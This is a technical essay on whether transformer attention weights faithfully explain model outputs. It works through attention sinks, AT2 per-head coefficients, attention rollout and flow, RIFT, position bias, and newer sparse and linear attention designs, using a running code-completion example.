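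Sinks also make it harder to describe what heads do. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write short Python programs that reproduce the attention patterns of individual heads. They then replaced the real patterns with the programs' output, starting with the heads that the programs fitted best. In TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, replacing up to about a quarter of all heads this way worked no better than switching them off. The researchers suggest that most of the heads replaced early were sinks that contributed very little. The heads whose attention patterns are easiest to explain may therefore be the least important ones.

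The simplest way to remove a sink from a heat map is to drop the first token and scale up the other weights, but this can make the map more misleading. Suppose an idle head gives 0.98 to the first token, 0.01 to a comment and 0.01 to everything else combined. After rescaling, the comment has a weight of 0.5 and looks important. Multiplying each weight by the length of the token's vector avoids this problem. If the comment's vector has a length of 2, it contributes 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. A working head that gives 0.4 to the definition, with the same vector length, contributes 0.8, so the corrected map still shows the difference between the working head and the idle one.

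### Weights have no sign

Suppose the programmer's file contains the comment `# apply_discount is deprecated`. A head may well attend to this comment while the model is choosing a function, and the heat map would highlight it as if it supported the choice. If deleting the comment raises the probability of `apply_discount` from 0.60 to 0.85, the comment was evidence against choosing that function.

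Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check for this kind of error. They take the token with the largest score and measure its influence by removing it. If the score and the influence have different signs, the explanation fails the test for that input. The comment has an influence of 0.60 − 0.85 = −0.25 but a positive attention weight, so the heat map fails.

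They applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets, with tasks ranging from rating reviews to answering questions about images. They removed each token in three ways (deleting it, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a blank) and averaged the results. Raw attention and attention multiplied by vector length did worst, which is unsurprising because neither can be negative. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient reduced the errors considerably, since a gradient can have either sign. Standard tests of faithfulness did not detect the problem because they check only whether a token matters, not which way it pushes the output.

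The test is harsh on diffuse attention because it counts a change of −0.0001 as a failure, just like a change of −0.25. If no single token has much effect, the sign of the change may be close to random, and even a sensible map would often fail.

An earlier attempt to correct attention weights also needed gradients to succeed. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) trained text classifiers that multiply each attention weight by a score learned for that word, regardless of context. They removed the top-ranked word from each text and counted how often the prediction changed. The table shows their results for dot-product attention, the kind transformers use, averaged over datasets and networks.

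| Ranking | Ordinary classifiers | With word scores |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 5.4% | 4.3–4.8% |
| Attention weight × gradient | 8.2% | 11.3–12.6% |

The word scores made the ranking by attention alone slightly worse. They helped only when the ranking also included the gradient.

Relevance propagation assigns positive and negative scores by working backwards from the output. It divides the chosen token's score among the inputs of each layer in proportion to what they contributed, so that the total stays the same. If three inputs contributed 4, 3 and −1 to a score of 6, those numbers are also their relevance. Attention makes this harder because a head multiplies weights by value vectors, and both depend on the text. AttnLRP, a version that Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, divides the relevance equally between the weights and the value vectors, and has a separate rule for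 passing relevance back through the softmax to the queries and keys. A token can therefore receive relevance for what a head read from it and for directing the head's attention elsewhere. But the result is no longer an attention map and is closer to the attribution methods that Bastings and Filippova recommended using instead.

### One coefficient per head

Correcting each head's weights doesn't settle how to combine a thousand heads into one map. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues show why an average can fail. In their example, the small language model Phi-3.5-mini reads a report on an American football game and has to give the length of a player's shortest field goal. As the model lists the three field goals, one head in layer 19 attends to exactly the three numbers the model needs, "27", "21" and "25", while two other heads attend to apparently unrelated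 parts of the report. The average over all heads is highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), learns how much to rely on each head:

1. The model responds to 2,000 prompts, each of which contains some text to work from.
2. For each response, the researchers hide about half of the text's tokens at random, 32 times over, by masking attention to them in every layer. Each time, they record how probable the original response still is.
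3. From the ordinary run without masking, they record how much attention each head gave to each token, averaged over the words of the response.
4. They search for one coefficient per head, so that the weighted attention predicts the recorded probabilities as well as possible.

The score of a token, or of a longer passage *s*, is then:

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ Aₕ(s)

Here Aₕ(s) is the total attention that head *h* gives to the passage and θₕ is the head's coefficient. Training starts with equal coefficients, which is the same as averaging, and adjusts them to increase the correlation between predictions and measurements. Llama-3.1-8B needs 1,024 coefficients. Learning them takes 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 runs of the model, but explaining a new response requires no further deletions.

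A case with two heads shows how the coefficients change a map:

| | Head A | Head B | Average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Comment | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Averaging the heads makes the comment look slightly more important than the definition. If masking experiments show that attention in head A predicts influence well and attention in head B predicts it poorly, AT2 might learn coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1. The definition then scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the comment scores 0.16.

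Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate such scores with the same two measures as in the ContextCite paper. The top-*k* drop is the effect of removing the *k* highest-scoring passages:

top-k drop = ln P(response | full text) − ln P(response | text without the top k)

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, its natural logarithm drops by ln 4, or about 1.39. With *k* = 5, this measure tests only whether a method finds the few most important passages.

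The linear datamodeling score tests all of the scores together. It removes random sets of passages, adds up the scores of those that remain, and computes Spearman's ρ between these sums and the actual probabilities. Suppose three lines have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1:

| Lines kept | Sum of scores | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
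| 3 only | 0.1 | 0.20 |

Two of the four rows swap places between the two rankings, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / 60 = 0.8. The scores would predict the effect of removing lines well but not perfectly.

They tested AT2 with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and questions about texts. They also tested it with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, asking which parts of its written reasoning led to its final answer. The main rival was a surrogate model fitted separately to each response, as in ContextCite. These are the results on both measures:

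| Method | Extra computation per response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | Reading the weights | Worse than AT2, and quite poor on Phi-3.5-mini |
| Size of the gradient | One backward pass | Worse than AT2 |
| Separate surrogate model | 32 to 256 runs | About as good as AT2 |
| AT2 | Less than half the time of one run | Good on all three models |

AT2 also did about as well after training on a general set of instructions as after training on the task in question, and coefficients learned from single tokens worked for whole sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2's scores to discard irrelevant passages before asking a question again. This improved the answers more than using the scores of a surrogate fitted from 32 runs.

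Averaging failed on Phi-3.5-mini but worked better on a Llama model, and the ContextCite paper found the same with a slightly older Phi model and a Llama model. The learned coefficients may explain why. In Phi-3.5-mini, the large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers, so an average includes many heads whose attention weights are a poor guide to influence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the large coefficients are spread more evenly over the layers. But the DeepSeek model has a similarly even spread, so this difference can't fully explain which models suit averaging.

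Some of the useful heads may be retrieval heads, which Wu and colleagues described in 2024 as heads that copy information directly from the context. Such heads would likely be involved when a model writes `apply_discount` after reading its definition. If ten of 1,024 heads give the definition a weight of 0.9 and the rest give it none, its average weight is 10 × 0.9 / 1,024, or about 0.009. That is less than half the weight of the darkest token in the programmer's file. AT2 could raise the definition's score by giving those ten heads large coefficients. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite retrieval heads as a motivation for AT2 but don't report whether its largest coefficients belong to them.

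### Does AT2 vindicate attention?

AT2 is good evidence that attention weights contain information about influence. With about a thousand fixed coefficients, it turns attention into useful predictions about texts and tasks not used in training. No coefficients could do this if attention had nothing to do with influence.

It is weaker evidence that attention explains outputs, because the masking experiments define influence and are needed to identify which heads to trust. As with ContextCite, the tests favour a method that learns to predict the effects of removal. A head can also be a good indicator without being a cause, since it might attend to the same tokens as another head that influences the output. To test whether the heads with large coefficients are causes, one would have to disable them and see whether the output changes.

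Cohen-Wang and colleagues compare AT2 with other attribution methods but not with a predictor trained on simple features, such as whether a word in the text also appears in the response and how recently the word appeared. Both are probably fair guides to a word's influence. If such a predictor did nearly as well as AT2, much of AT2's success would come from learning what influential words look like, and less from anything specific to attention.

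AT2 leaves some of the earlier problems unsolved. It uses the raw attention weights without the lengths of the value vectors. Each head's coefficient can be negative, but it is the same for every token, so if a head attends to evidence both for and against an output, both get scores with the same sign. The scores are added together, as in ContextCite, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores interactions between tokens. They also point out that attention supports the model's predictions for all possible next words. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 probably attends to evidence for both, whichever word it then writes.

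For the programmer, AT2 would work best for choosing which lines to test. It could rank her 80 lines almost instantly, and the editor could then delete each of the top five in turn, which takes five runs instead of 80. The coefficients would have to be learned from code, or at least tested on it, because all of the published evaluations use ordinary text.

### What remains to be read in current models

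All of these corrections assume that a model computes one weight for every earlier token in every layer, but many recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, no longer compute all of these weights.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 93 layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes 69 of them as linear attention layers and the other 24 as gated layers that attend to the full text. In K3.1 Pro, released in November, those 24 layers are also sparse. A learned component selects up to 2,048 earlier positions, and the layer attends only to these. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) reports that Qwen3-Next, a 2025 model from Alibaba, also combines linear and gated attention, in a ratio of three to one.

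Other models have kept the softmax but limit what it covers. GLM-5.4, from November 2026, uses sparse attention. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, it runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, with a window of only 128 tokens the second time. MiniMax M3 has its own form of sparse attention, according to Raschka's *attention mechanism distribution*. Its predecessor, M2, had gone back from linear to full attention, so the field is not moving in a single direction. DeepSeek V4 alternates between two kinds of layer that compress the text before attending to it, as Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explains.

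| Design | Examples | What an attention weight describes |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | Qwen3-Next, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | One token, before the gate scales the head's output |
| Sparse | Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.4, MiniMax M3 | One of the selected tokens |
| Compressed | DeepSeek V4 | A group of neighbouring tokens |
| Linear | Qwen3-Next, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | The layer has no softmax weights |

Gates should make attention maps easier to read by removing the sinks, but they also add a factor that the maps don't show. If a head gives the definition a weight of 0.5 and its gate multiplies everything by 0.02, the definition contributes almost nothing. A corrected map therefore has to multiply the weight by the gate as well as by the length of the vector.

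Sparse attention makes a large difference only in long texts. With a limit of 2,048 positions, K3.1 Pro can still attend to every token of a 1,000-token file. In a context of a million tokens, each position could attend to at most about 0.2% of the text, and the rest of the map would be blank. A token left blank on the map could still have influenced the output through the linear layers or through one of the selected tokens. The map also wouldn't show why the model selected those positions, because the selection happens before the softmax.

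With compression, each attention weight covers a longer stretch of text. According to Lockwood's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, one kind of layer shortens the stored text by a factor of four and selects the top 1,024 of the resulting entries. The other kind shortens it by a factor of 128 and attends to all the resulting entries. The programmer's file becomes about 250 entries in the first kind of layer and eight in the second. Each of those eight entries covers roughly a dozen lines of code, so a weight on one can't distinguish the definition of `apply_discount` from the functions around it.

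Linear attention changes the most. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) trace the design in Kimi K3 back to the idea of removing the softmax. In the simplest version, the head's sum can then be rearranged:

Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ = qᵢ Σⱼ kⱼᵀvⱼ

The sum on the right is a single matrix that the model updates as it reads, so it doesn't have to store each token's key and value vectors. In Kimi K3, this matrix has 128 × 128 entries (codepointer, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*). It stays the same size whether the file has 1,000 tokens or a million.

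The left-hand side still looks like an attention map, with qᵢ·kⱼ in place of the weight, and a researcher could compute those numbers afterwards. But they can be negative and don't add up to 1. With a query of 1 and keys of 2, −1 and 1, the three tokens would get 2, −1 and 1. These numbers would at least have signs, although the signs apply to value vectors and not directly to the output. The calculation is more complicated in Kimi K3 because the model can also weaken or overwrite what earlier tokens stored in the matrix, so how much a definition still counts depends on all the code after it.

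A map of Kimi K3 made only from softmax weights would cover 24 of its 93 layers. *Kimi K3*, the model card, lists 96 heads per layer, so AT2 could still learn one coefficient for each of 24 × 96 = 2,304 heads. But if the name `apply_discount` reached the output mainly through the linear layers, those heads might give its definition little attention, and no choice of coefficients could then show the definition's influence.

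## Do many weak attention links add up to influence?

Even in a model that computes every softmax weight, correcting the weights one at a time can miss influence that is spread across many of them. The upper layers attend to positions that already mix many tokens, so the definition of `apply_discount` could reach the completion through dozens of later positions, each with a weight too small to show on a heat map. Adding up these routes might reveal an influence that no single map shows.

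In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways to do this. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural, for example after "the key to the cabinets". Its attention was almost uniform above the third layer. They then blanked out each word in turn and measured the change in the prediction. The rank correlation between the attention weights and these changes was 0.69 in the first layer but only 0.29 in the last.

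### Attention rollout and attention flow

Attention rollout starts by averaging the heads in each layer, which gives a table of weights W with one row for each reading position. The residual stream also carries each position's old vector forward, so Abnar and Zuidema give half of the total to that vector and half to attention. Then they multiply the tables for all the layers:

rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁, where A = 0.5W + 0.5I

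I is the identity matrix, in which each position takes everything from itself. Multiplying the tables gives the same result as multiplying the link strengths along each route from a token to the output and then adding the products.

Suppose a two-layer model has read `def rate(` and has to predict the next token. These are its weights, with layer 2 shown only for the last position:

| Reading position | Attention to `def`, `rate`, `(` | After adding the residual |
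|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, `def` | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Layer 1, `rate` | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| Layer 1, `(` | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
| Layer 2, `(` | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.05, 0.35, 0.6 |

Information from `def` can reach the prediction in three ways:

- It stays at `def` in layer 1 and moves to `(` in layer 2: 1 × 0.05 = 0.05.
- It moves to `rate` and then to `(`: 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14.
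- It moves to `(` in layer 1 and stays there: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

The rollout score of `def` is therefore 0.25, although its weight in layer 2 is only 0.1. More than half of the score comes through `rate`. By the same method, `rate` gets 0.27 and `(` gets 0.48, and the three scores add up to 1.

Attention flow treats the same links as pipes and calculates how much could flow from a token to the output. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For `def`, the three routes carry 0.05, 0.35 and 0.1, so its flow is 0.5. The flow is 0.45 for `rate` and 0.6 for `(`. Flow therefore ranks `def` above `rate`, while rollout and the layer 2 weights rank `rate` above `def`.

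In the verb model, rollout and flow over all six layers correlated at 0.71 and 0.70 with the effects of blanking out words, far above the 0.29 for the last layer's weights. Results on other models were weaker. In a small version of BERT that classifies film reviews, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for the last layer's weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) masked the top-ranked words in five text classification datasets. On four of the five, masking the words ranked highest by rollout disturbed the predictions less than masking those ranked highest by raw attention. Flow did better than raw attention on four, and it improved on all five when they multiplied the weights by their gradients.

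Both methods count every weight as a real transfer of information. If a head spreads its attention over 1,000 tokens because it has nothing to retrieve, all 1,000 weights still enter the sum, even if the value vectors are very short. The sum also ignores direction. A hundred contributions of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all push the output the same way, but typically to only about 0.1 if their signs are random. Many weak links can therefore add up to a strong influence, but the weights alone don't show whether they do.

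### Early tokens have more routes

Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a causal mask. They warned that in a decoder, the kind of transformer that writes text from left to right, both methods would favour the first tokens.

The reason is a matter of counting. In each layer, information can stay where it is or move to a later position. A route from a token at position *s* to the answer at position *t* has to divide the distance *t* − *s* among the *L* layers, and the number of ways to do this is a binomial coefficient:

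N(s, t) = C(t − s + L − 1, L − 1)

With two layers, this gives three routes from `def`, two from `rate` and one from `(`, as in the example. With 28 layers, there are 28 routes from the previous token and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) uses the same routes to derive a limit on how sensitive a model's output can be to each token.

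Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, calculate rollout and flow for the case where every link has the same strength *c*. Rollout then equals c^L × N(s, t), and flow equals c(t − s + 1). Both scores depend only on how far back the token is.

Real weights are not equal, but flow still has a limit that depends heavily on position. It can't exceed the total strength of the last layer's links to the answer from position *s* and all later positions. This total can't fall as *s* moves further back. Jin and colleagues found that flow equals this limit exactly in the instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. If the same were true for the programmer's file, and the last layer gave each of the 1,000 tokens a weight of 0.001, a token 100 positions back would have a flow of about 0.55, and a token 500 positions back would have about 0.75. These values would be the same whether the token was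 the definition of `apply_discount` or a comma.

Rollout has a similar problem. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that without the residual stream, the product of the attention tables converges on the first token as layers are added, regardless of the text. Including the residual stream slows this convergence. When Jin and colleagues computed rollout for two Qwen3 models, it favoured recent tokens over the first two layers but early tokens over all 28.

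*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows rollout maps for six models, including BERT and Llama 3.2. The scores are concentrated on a few unimportant tokens, and the maps for different sentences are hard to tell apart. The causal mask can't explain this in BERT, which doesn't have one, so attention sinks are a likely cause there.

### Scoring only the best route

Jin and colleagues began by testing another measure that adds up all routes, and it did badly. They then tried scoring each token by its single best route, a method they call RIFT. They treat the links as wires in an electrical circuit. A link of strength *c* has a resistance of 1/*c*, and resistances along a route add up:

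RIFT(s) = 1 / (lowest total resistance of any route from s to t)

For `def`, the best route goes through `rate` and has a resistance of 1/0.4 + 1/0.35 = 5.36, so the score of `def` is 0.19, compared with 0.22 for `rate` and 0.34 for `(`.

In RIFT, a single weak link gives a route a large penalty. In a 28-layer model, staying at the same position adds between 1 and 2 per layer to the penalty. Moving to the answer adds 2 divided by the attention weight, which is 4 for a weight of 0.5, 40 for 0.05 and 2,000 for 0.001. A token whose links are all very weak therefore scores close to zero, no matter how many there are. Unlike rollout, RIFT is based on the assumption that weak links don't add up to much.

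Jin and colleagues tested this on 576 new prompts, after finalizing their code and success criteria. They used three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Most prompts contained short records such as "river: M", and the model had to give the letter for one word. In two-hop prompts, the word led to a second word, which led to the letter. In first-value prompts, each word appeared with two different letters, and the model had to give the first. The other 128 prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD, with one-word answers.

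In each prompt, they chose 12 words and replaced each one twice with a random word of the same kind. They measured a word's influence as the average size of the resulting change in the model's preference for its answer. The table shows the average rank correlation between each score and this influence. "Nearness" ranks words by how close they are to the end of the prompt.

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Rollout | Flow | Nearness |
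|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a letter | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Two-hop lookup | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| First value | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

Over nine datasets, each pairing one model with one set of prompts, RIFT's correlation with the measured effects of replacing words ranged from 0.52 to 0.68. It beat rollout by 0.23 to 0.50, flow by 0.44 to 0.65 and nearness by 0.41 to 0.88. The measurements are noisy, since the effects of two random replacements for the same word correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT's correlation with the effect of one replacement was 77 to 96% as high as the correlation between the two replacements. RIFT scored a whole prompt in at most 3.4 milliseconds.

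Flow was almost purely a measure of position. In 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, it ranked the 12 words exactly from earliest to latest. In Llama, its correlation with nearness was −0.67 to −0.55. Rollout's correlation with nearness was −0.91 to −0.54 across all the datasets. Measured influence had almost no relation to position, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.12.

### How much of this is due to the best route?

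Much simpler scores did nearly as well as RIFT. One averaged the heads in each layer, then took the largest weight that the answer position gave a word in any layer. It trailed RIFT by 0.03 to 0.20, although the difference was statistically significant in eight of the nine datasets. Another scored each route only by its weakest link and tied with RIFT in four of the datasets.

This is less surprising because, in 94 to 100% of prompts, the best route for the word that holds the answer moved between positions only once. It stayed at the word for most of the layers and then jumped to the answer position. In the Qwen3 models, the jump on the record tasks usually came at one particular layer, which would fit with retrieval heads, though Jin and colleagues didn't disable that layer to check. So RIFT mostly measures one direct link, and most of its advantage over rollout probably comes from using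 the strongest link instead of the sum.

The tasks also favour a single strong link, because a model that has to copy the letter M from one record needs little else from the prompt. On the record tasks, a score that only marked the words of the relevant records would have had a correlation with influence of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's 0.52 to 0.63. Among the other words, RIFT's correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33, partly because their effects were small and hard to measure. If weak links matter, they should matter most for words like these. RIFT's correlations for such words were higher in the Wikipedia paragraphs, at 0.44 and 0.42 in the two models.

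No prompt had more than 307 tokens, and every answer was a single token. The Wikipedia tests included only questions that the models answered correctly. Replacing one word at a time also misses the influence of words that can stand in for one another, such as those in the two lines that each show that `orders` is a list. The results are good evidence that rollout and flow are poor guides to where a model found a fact, but weak evidence about a line of code that depends on fifty earlier lines.

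### Other tests on decoders

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, also found that rollout did badly on SQuAD questions, this time with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They measured how high each method ranked the words of the correct answer in the text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random scores got 0.113, rollout 0.147 and AttnLRP, the relevance propagation method, 0.565. Their own method got 0.601. It takes the strongest weight that any head gives a word in each layer and multiplies these weights across the layers.

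When they averaged the heads instead of taking the strongest, their method still scored 0.570, so choosing the strongest head explains little of its lead over rollout. More of the lead probably comes from using only direct links from the answer to the text and ignoring routes through other words. Both this test and RIFT's concern where a short answer came from.

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) joined a story passage to a science passage and asked a question about the science. They scored each method by the share of its total attribution that fell on the relevant words of the science passage, minus the share that fell on the story. Rollout came last of ten methods on all four models, scoring from −0.39 to −0.52. But the story always came first, so any method that favours early tokens was bound to do badly, and any that favours recent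 tokens had an unfair advantage. The best method also scores up to 5.10, although a difference between two shares can't be more than 1. I would use this comparison only as evidence that rollout favours early text.

### Can one correct for position?

Jin and colleagues tested only the standard versions of rollout and flow, although Abnar and Zuidema had recommended adjusting them for decoders. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), Metzger, Siber and colleagues proposed such an adjustment for flow. They require that every token get the same score when all links are equally strong. In that case flow is c(t − s + 1), so dividing it by t − s + 1, the number of positions from the token to the answer, meets the requirement.

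This works for equal links, but it can overcorrect once half of each link table is assigned to the residual stream. In the programmer's file, the tokens 500 and 100 positions back had flows of about 0.75 and 0.55. Dividing these flows by 501 and 101 gives 0.0015 and 0.0055, while the token just before the answer gets 0.25. The adjusted score strongly favours recent tokens and still doesn't depend on what the tokens are.

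*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the residual share, measuring it in each layer from the lengths of the vectors and using it to compute rollout. The usual 50% is only a convention, but it has a large effect in a deep model. With that share, the part of a vector that never leaves its own residual stream would be 0.5²⁸ after 28 layers, or about four billionths. If attention contributed only 5% in each layer, it would be 0.95²⁸, or about 24%.

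They then compared rollout with gradients at each position, averaged over many texts. They measured the mismatch as the average distance the rollout scores would have to move along the text to match the gradients. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, this distance fell from 0.60 of the text's length with the usual 50% to 0.09 with the measured shares. That is a large improvement, but it concerns average positions, and a method could match those perfectly yet fail to distinguish the definition of `apply_discount` from the comment next to it.

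Their results also show that, averaged over many texts, early and recent tokens had more influence than those in the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives a similar U-shaped pattern for untrained models. This effect of position is compatible with the near-zero correlations in the RIFT experiment, where the relevant record could be almost anywhere and mattered much more than the words around it. A good correction should therefore keep the real effect of position and remove only the part that comes from counting routes. None of these studies tests how well a corrected rollout or flow ranks the tokens of a single prompt.

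### An experiment that could settle the question

The missing test is one where many tokens each contribute a little. Naming style in code would be a good case. Suppose a file has 40 functions with names like `load_orders`, and the model is about to name a new one. It will probably use underscores too, and no single earlier name is responsible for that. For comparison, the same file could include a function call whose argument the model has to copy from a single definition.

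Researchers could rewrite random groups of 1, 5, 20 or all 40 names in the style of `loadOrders`, wherever they occur, and measure how the probability of the whole new name changes. Groups are needed because changing one name out of 40 may have no visible effect. The names should be in random positions, and the files should range from 1,000 to perhaps 100,000 tokens. Researchers could compare RIFT, the strongest single weight, rollout with measured residual shares, and flow with a correction for position.

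If weak links add up, the sum of a group's corrected rollout scores should predict the effect of rewriting that group better than its highest RIFT score does. This advantage should grow with the number of names that matter and disappear for the copied argument. If the strongest link predicts both cases equally well, most of the faint weights on a heat map are probably irrelevant. Both measures could also fail, for example because the model stores the naming style at a few positions early on and reads it from there.

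A second measurement could test that possibility. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes how to mask attention to an earlier part of the text while the model writes. This blocks only the direct links, whereas replacing the text also removes the indirect ones. If masking attention to the 40 names has little effect on the new name but rewriting them changes it, their influence must have passed through other tokens. Rollout is meant to count these indirect routes, which the strongest direct weight leaves out.

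## Does widely spread attention mean widely spread influence?

Suppose an attention head gives each of 100 tokens a weight of 0.01, and each token's effect on an answer's score is that weight times how far its value vector pushes the score up or down. In one text, a single token pushes the score up by 50 and the other 99 do nothing, so that token supplies the whole effect of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. In another text, every token pushes the score up by 0.5, so each supplies 0.005 and the total is again 0.5. The same attention weights are therefore compatible with one influential token or 100 equally influential ones.

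One way to distinguish the two cases is to replace 50 randomly chosen tokens with neutral ones that get the same weight but don't push the answer either way. If one token has all the influence, the effect either stays at 0.5 or drops to 0. If all 100 contribute equally, it drops to 0.25 every time. Deleting the 50 tokens would be less informative, because the remaining weights would rise to 0.02. In the text with shared influence, the effect would still be 0.5, as if the deleted tokens had contributed nothing, although Shapley values would give all 100 tokens equal credit.

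### Why attention maps come out flat

An attention map averaged over heads can be flat even when every head is focused, which can be checked by looking at each head separately. Averaging over positions can also make a focused head look diffuse. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current word. About 60% of the weight went to attention sinks. In the median head, the most common operation received only 23% of the remaining weight, and Oskin classifies 1,005 of the heads as diffuse. But these figures are totals over 102,400 positions in novels, so a head that attends sharply to the previous token at one position and to a distant word at the next would count as diffuse even though its attention is focused at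 each position.

Averaged attention still contains some information about influence. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) averaged the attention each token receives over all heads and all later positions. They compared this with a gradient-based measure of how strongly the token affects the model's later predictions. After removing the effect of position, they found a rank correlation in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, of 0.53 for the raw weights and 0.64 for weights multiplied by vector length. However, averaged attention agreed about as well with the influence they measured in two kinds of model that have no attention. Averaged attention may therefore mostly show which words matter to language models in general. It also covers a whole document rather than one completion.

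Some heads do average over the text. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) describes heads, especially in BERT's lower layers, that typically give no word more than 10% of their attention, so their output is roughly an unordered average of the sentence. In the last layer, attention from BERT's classification token had an average entropy of 3.89, or an effective number of about 49 tokens. BERT uses this token to judge whether one passage follows another, so it makes sense for the token to gather information from the whole input. A similar head could help a code model detect that a file is written in Python. Replacing any single token would have little effect on that head's output, but replacing all of them would change it substantially.

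One can identify such a head by making its weights exactly equal and checking that its output hardly changes. A broader test is to replace a head with its usual behaviour. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, did this for every head at once, using averages for each entry in the vocabulary. Early in training, the replacement did not change the prediction loss of three Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It began to increase the loss at about the time the models learned to continue patterns from earlier in the text. Trained models therefore need attention that responds to the particular text, even if some of their heads behave mostly the same way on any text.

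Attention can also be spread out when the influence comes from one part of the input. For example, a head in an upper layer may spread its weight over many positions that have all picked up information from the definition of `apply_discount`. Replacing the definition would change the vectors at all of these positions, but replacing any one of the tokens there would change little. Sharply focused attention doesn't guarantee concentrated influence either, because a head may put all its weight on a newline whose vector summarizes the twenty lines before it.

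### Long texts flatten the softmax

Attention also spreads out simply because a text is long. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if a head's scores stay within a fixed range, every weight must shrink towards zero as the text grows. If the highest score exceeds the lowest by δ, no weight can be larger than:

e^δ / n, where n is the number of tokens

Suppose one token scores 5 points higher than all the others. Softmax gives it a weight of 0.13 in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.0015 in a text of 100,000. To get half of the weight, it would need a lead of 6.9 points in the shorter text and 11.5 in the longer one. Entmax, an alternative to softmax that can set weights to exactly zero, can avoid this dilution. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that if *k* important tokens score far enough above the rest, each can keep about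 1/*k* of the weight, however long the text is.

When an important token's attention weight shrinks, its influence can shrink too. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to find the document in its context that answers a query. With 500 documents, the right one supplied 91% of the output of a key attention layer, measured by vector length. With 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, it supplied 1%. The length of the layer's output fell by only 36%, so the output now came mostly from a mixture of irrelevant documents. The share of queries that the model answered correctly fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

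In this case, the flat map correctly indicated that the right document had lost its influence. One version of the model multiplied its attention scores by a factor that grows with the number of documents. It answered roughly 17% of the queries correctly, which supports the diagnosis. A programmer could test for the same cause in a 1,000-token file by adding unrelated code. If the top weights shrink but the completion stays the same, the flattening is harmless.

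### When the output needs many tokens

Influence ought to be spread out when a model is counting. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered short records through texts of about 10,000 tokens and asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B how many there were. When the models had to answer immediately, some heads spread their attention over most of the records. Shan and colleagues calculated an effective number of records, in the same way as an effective number of tokens, and it averaged about 80% of the actual number in both models.

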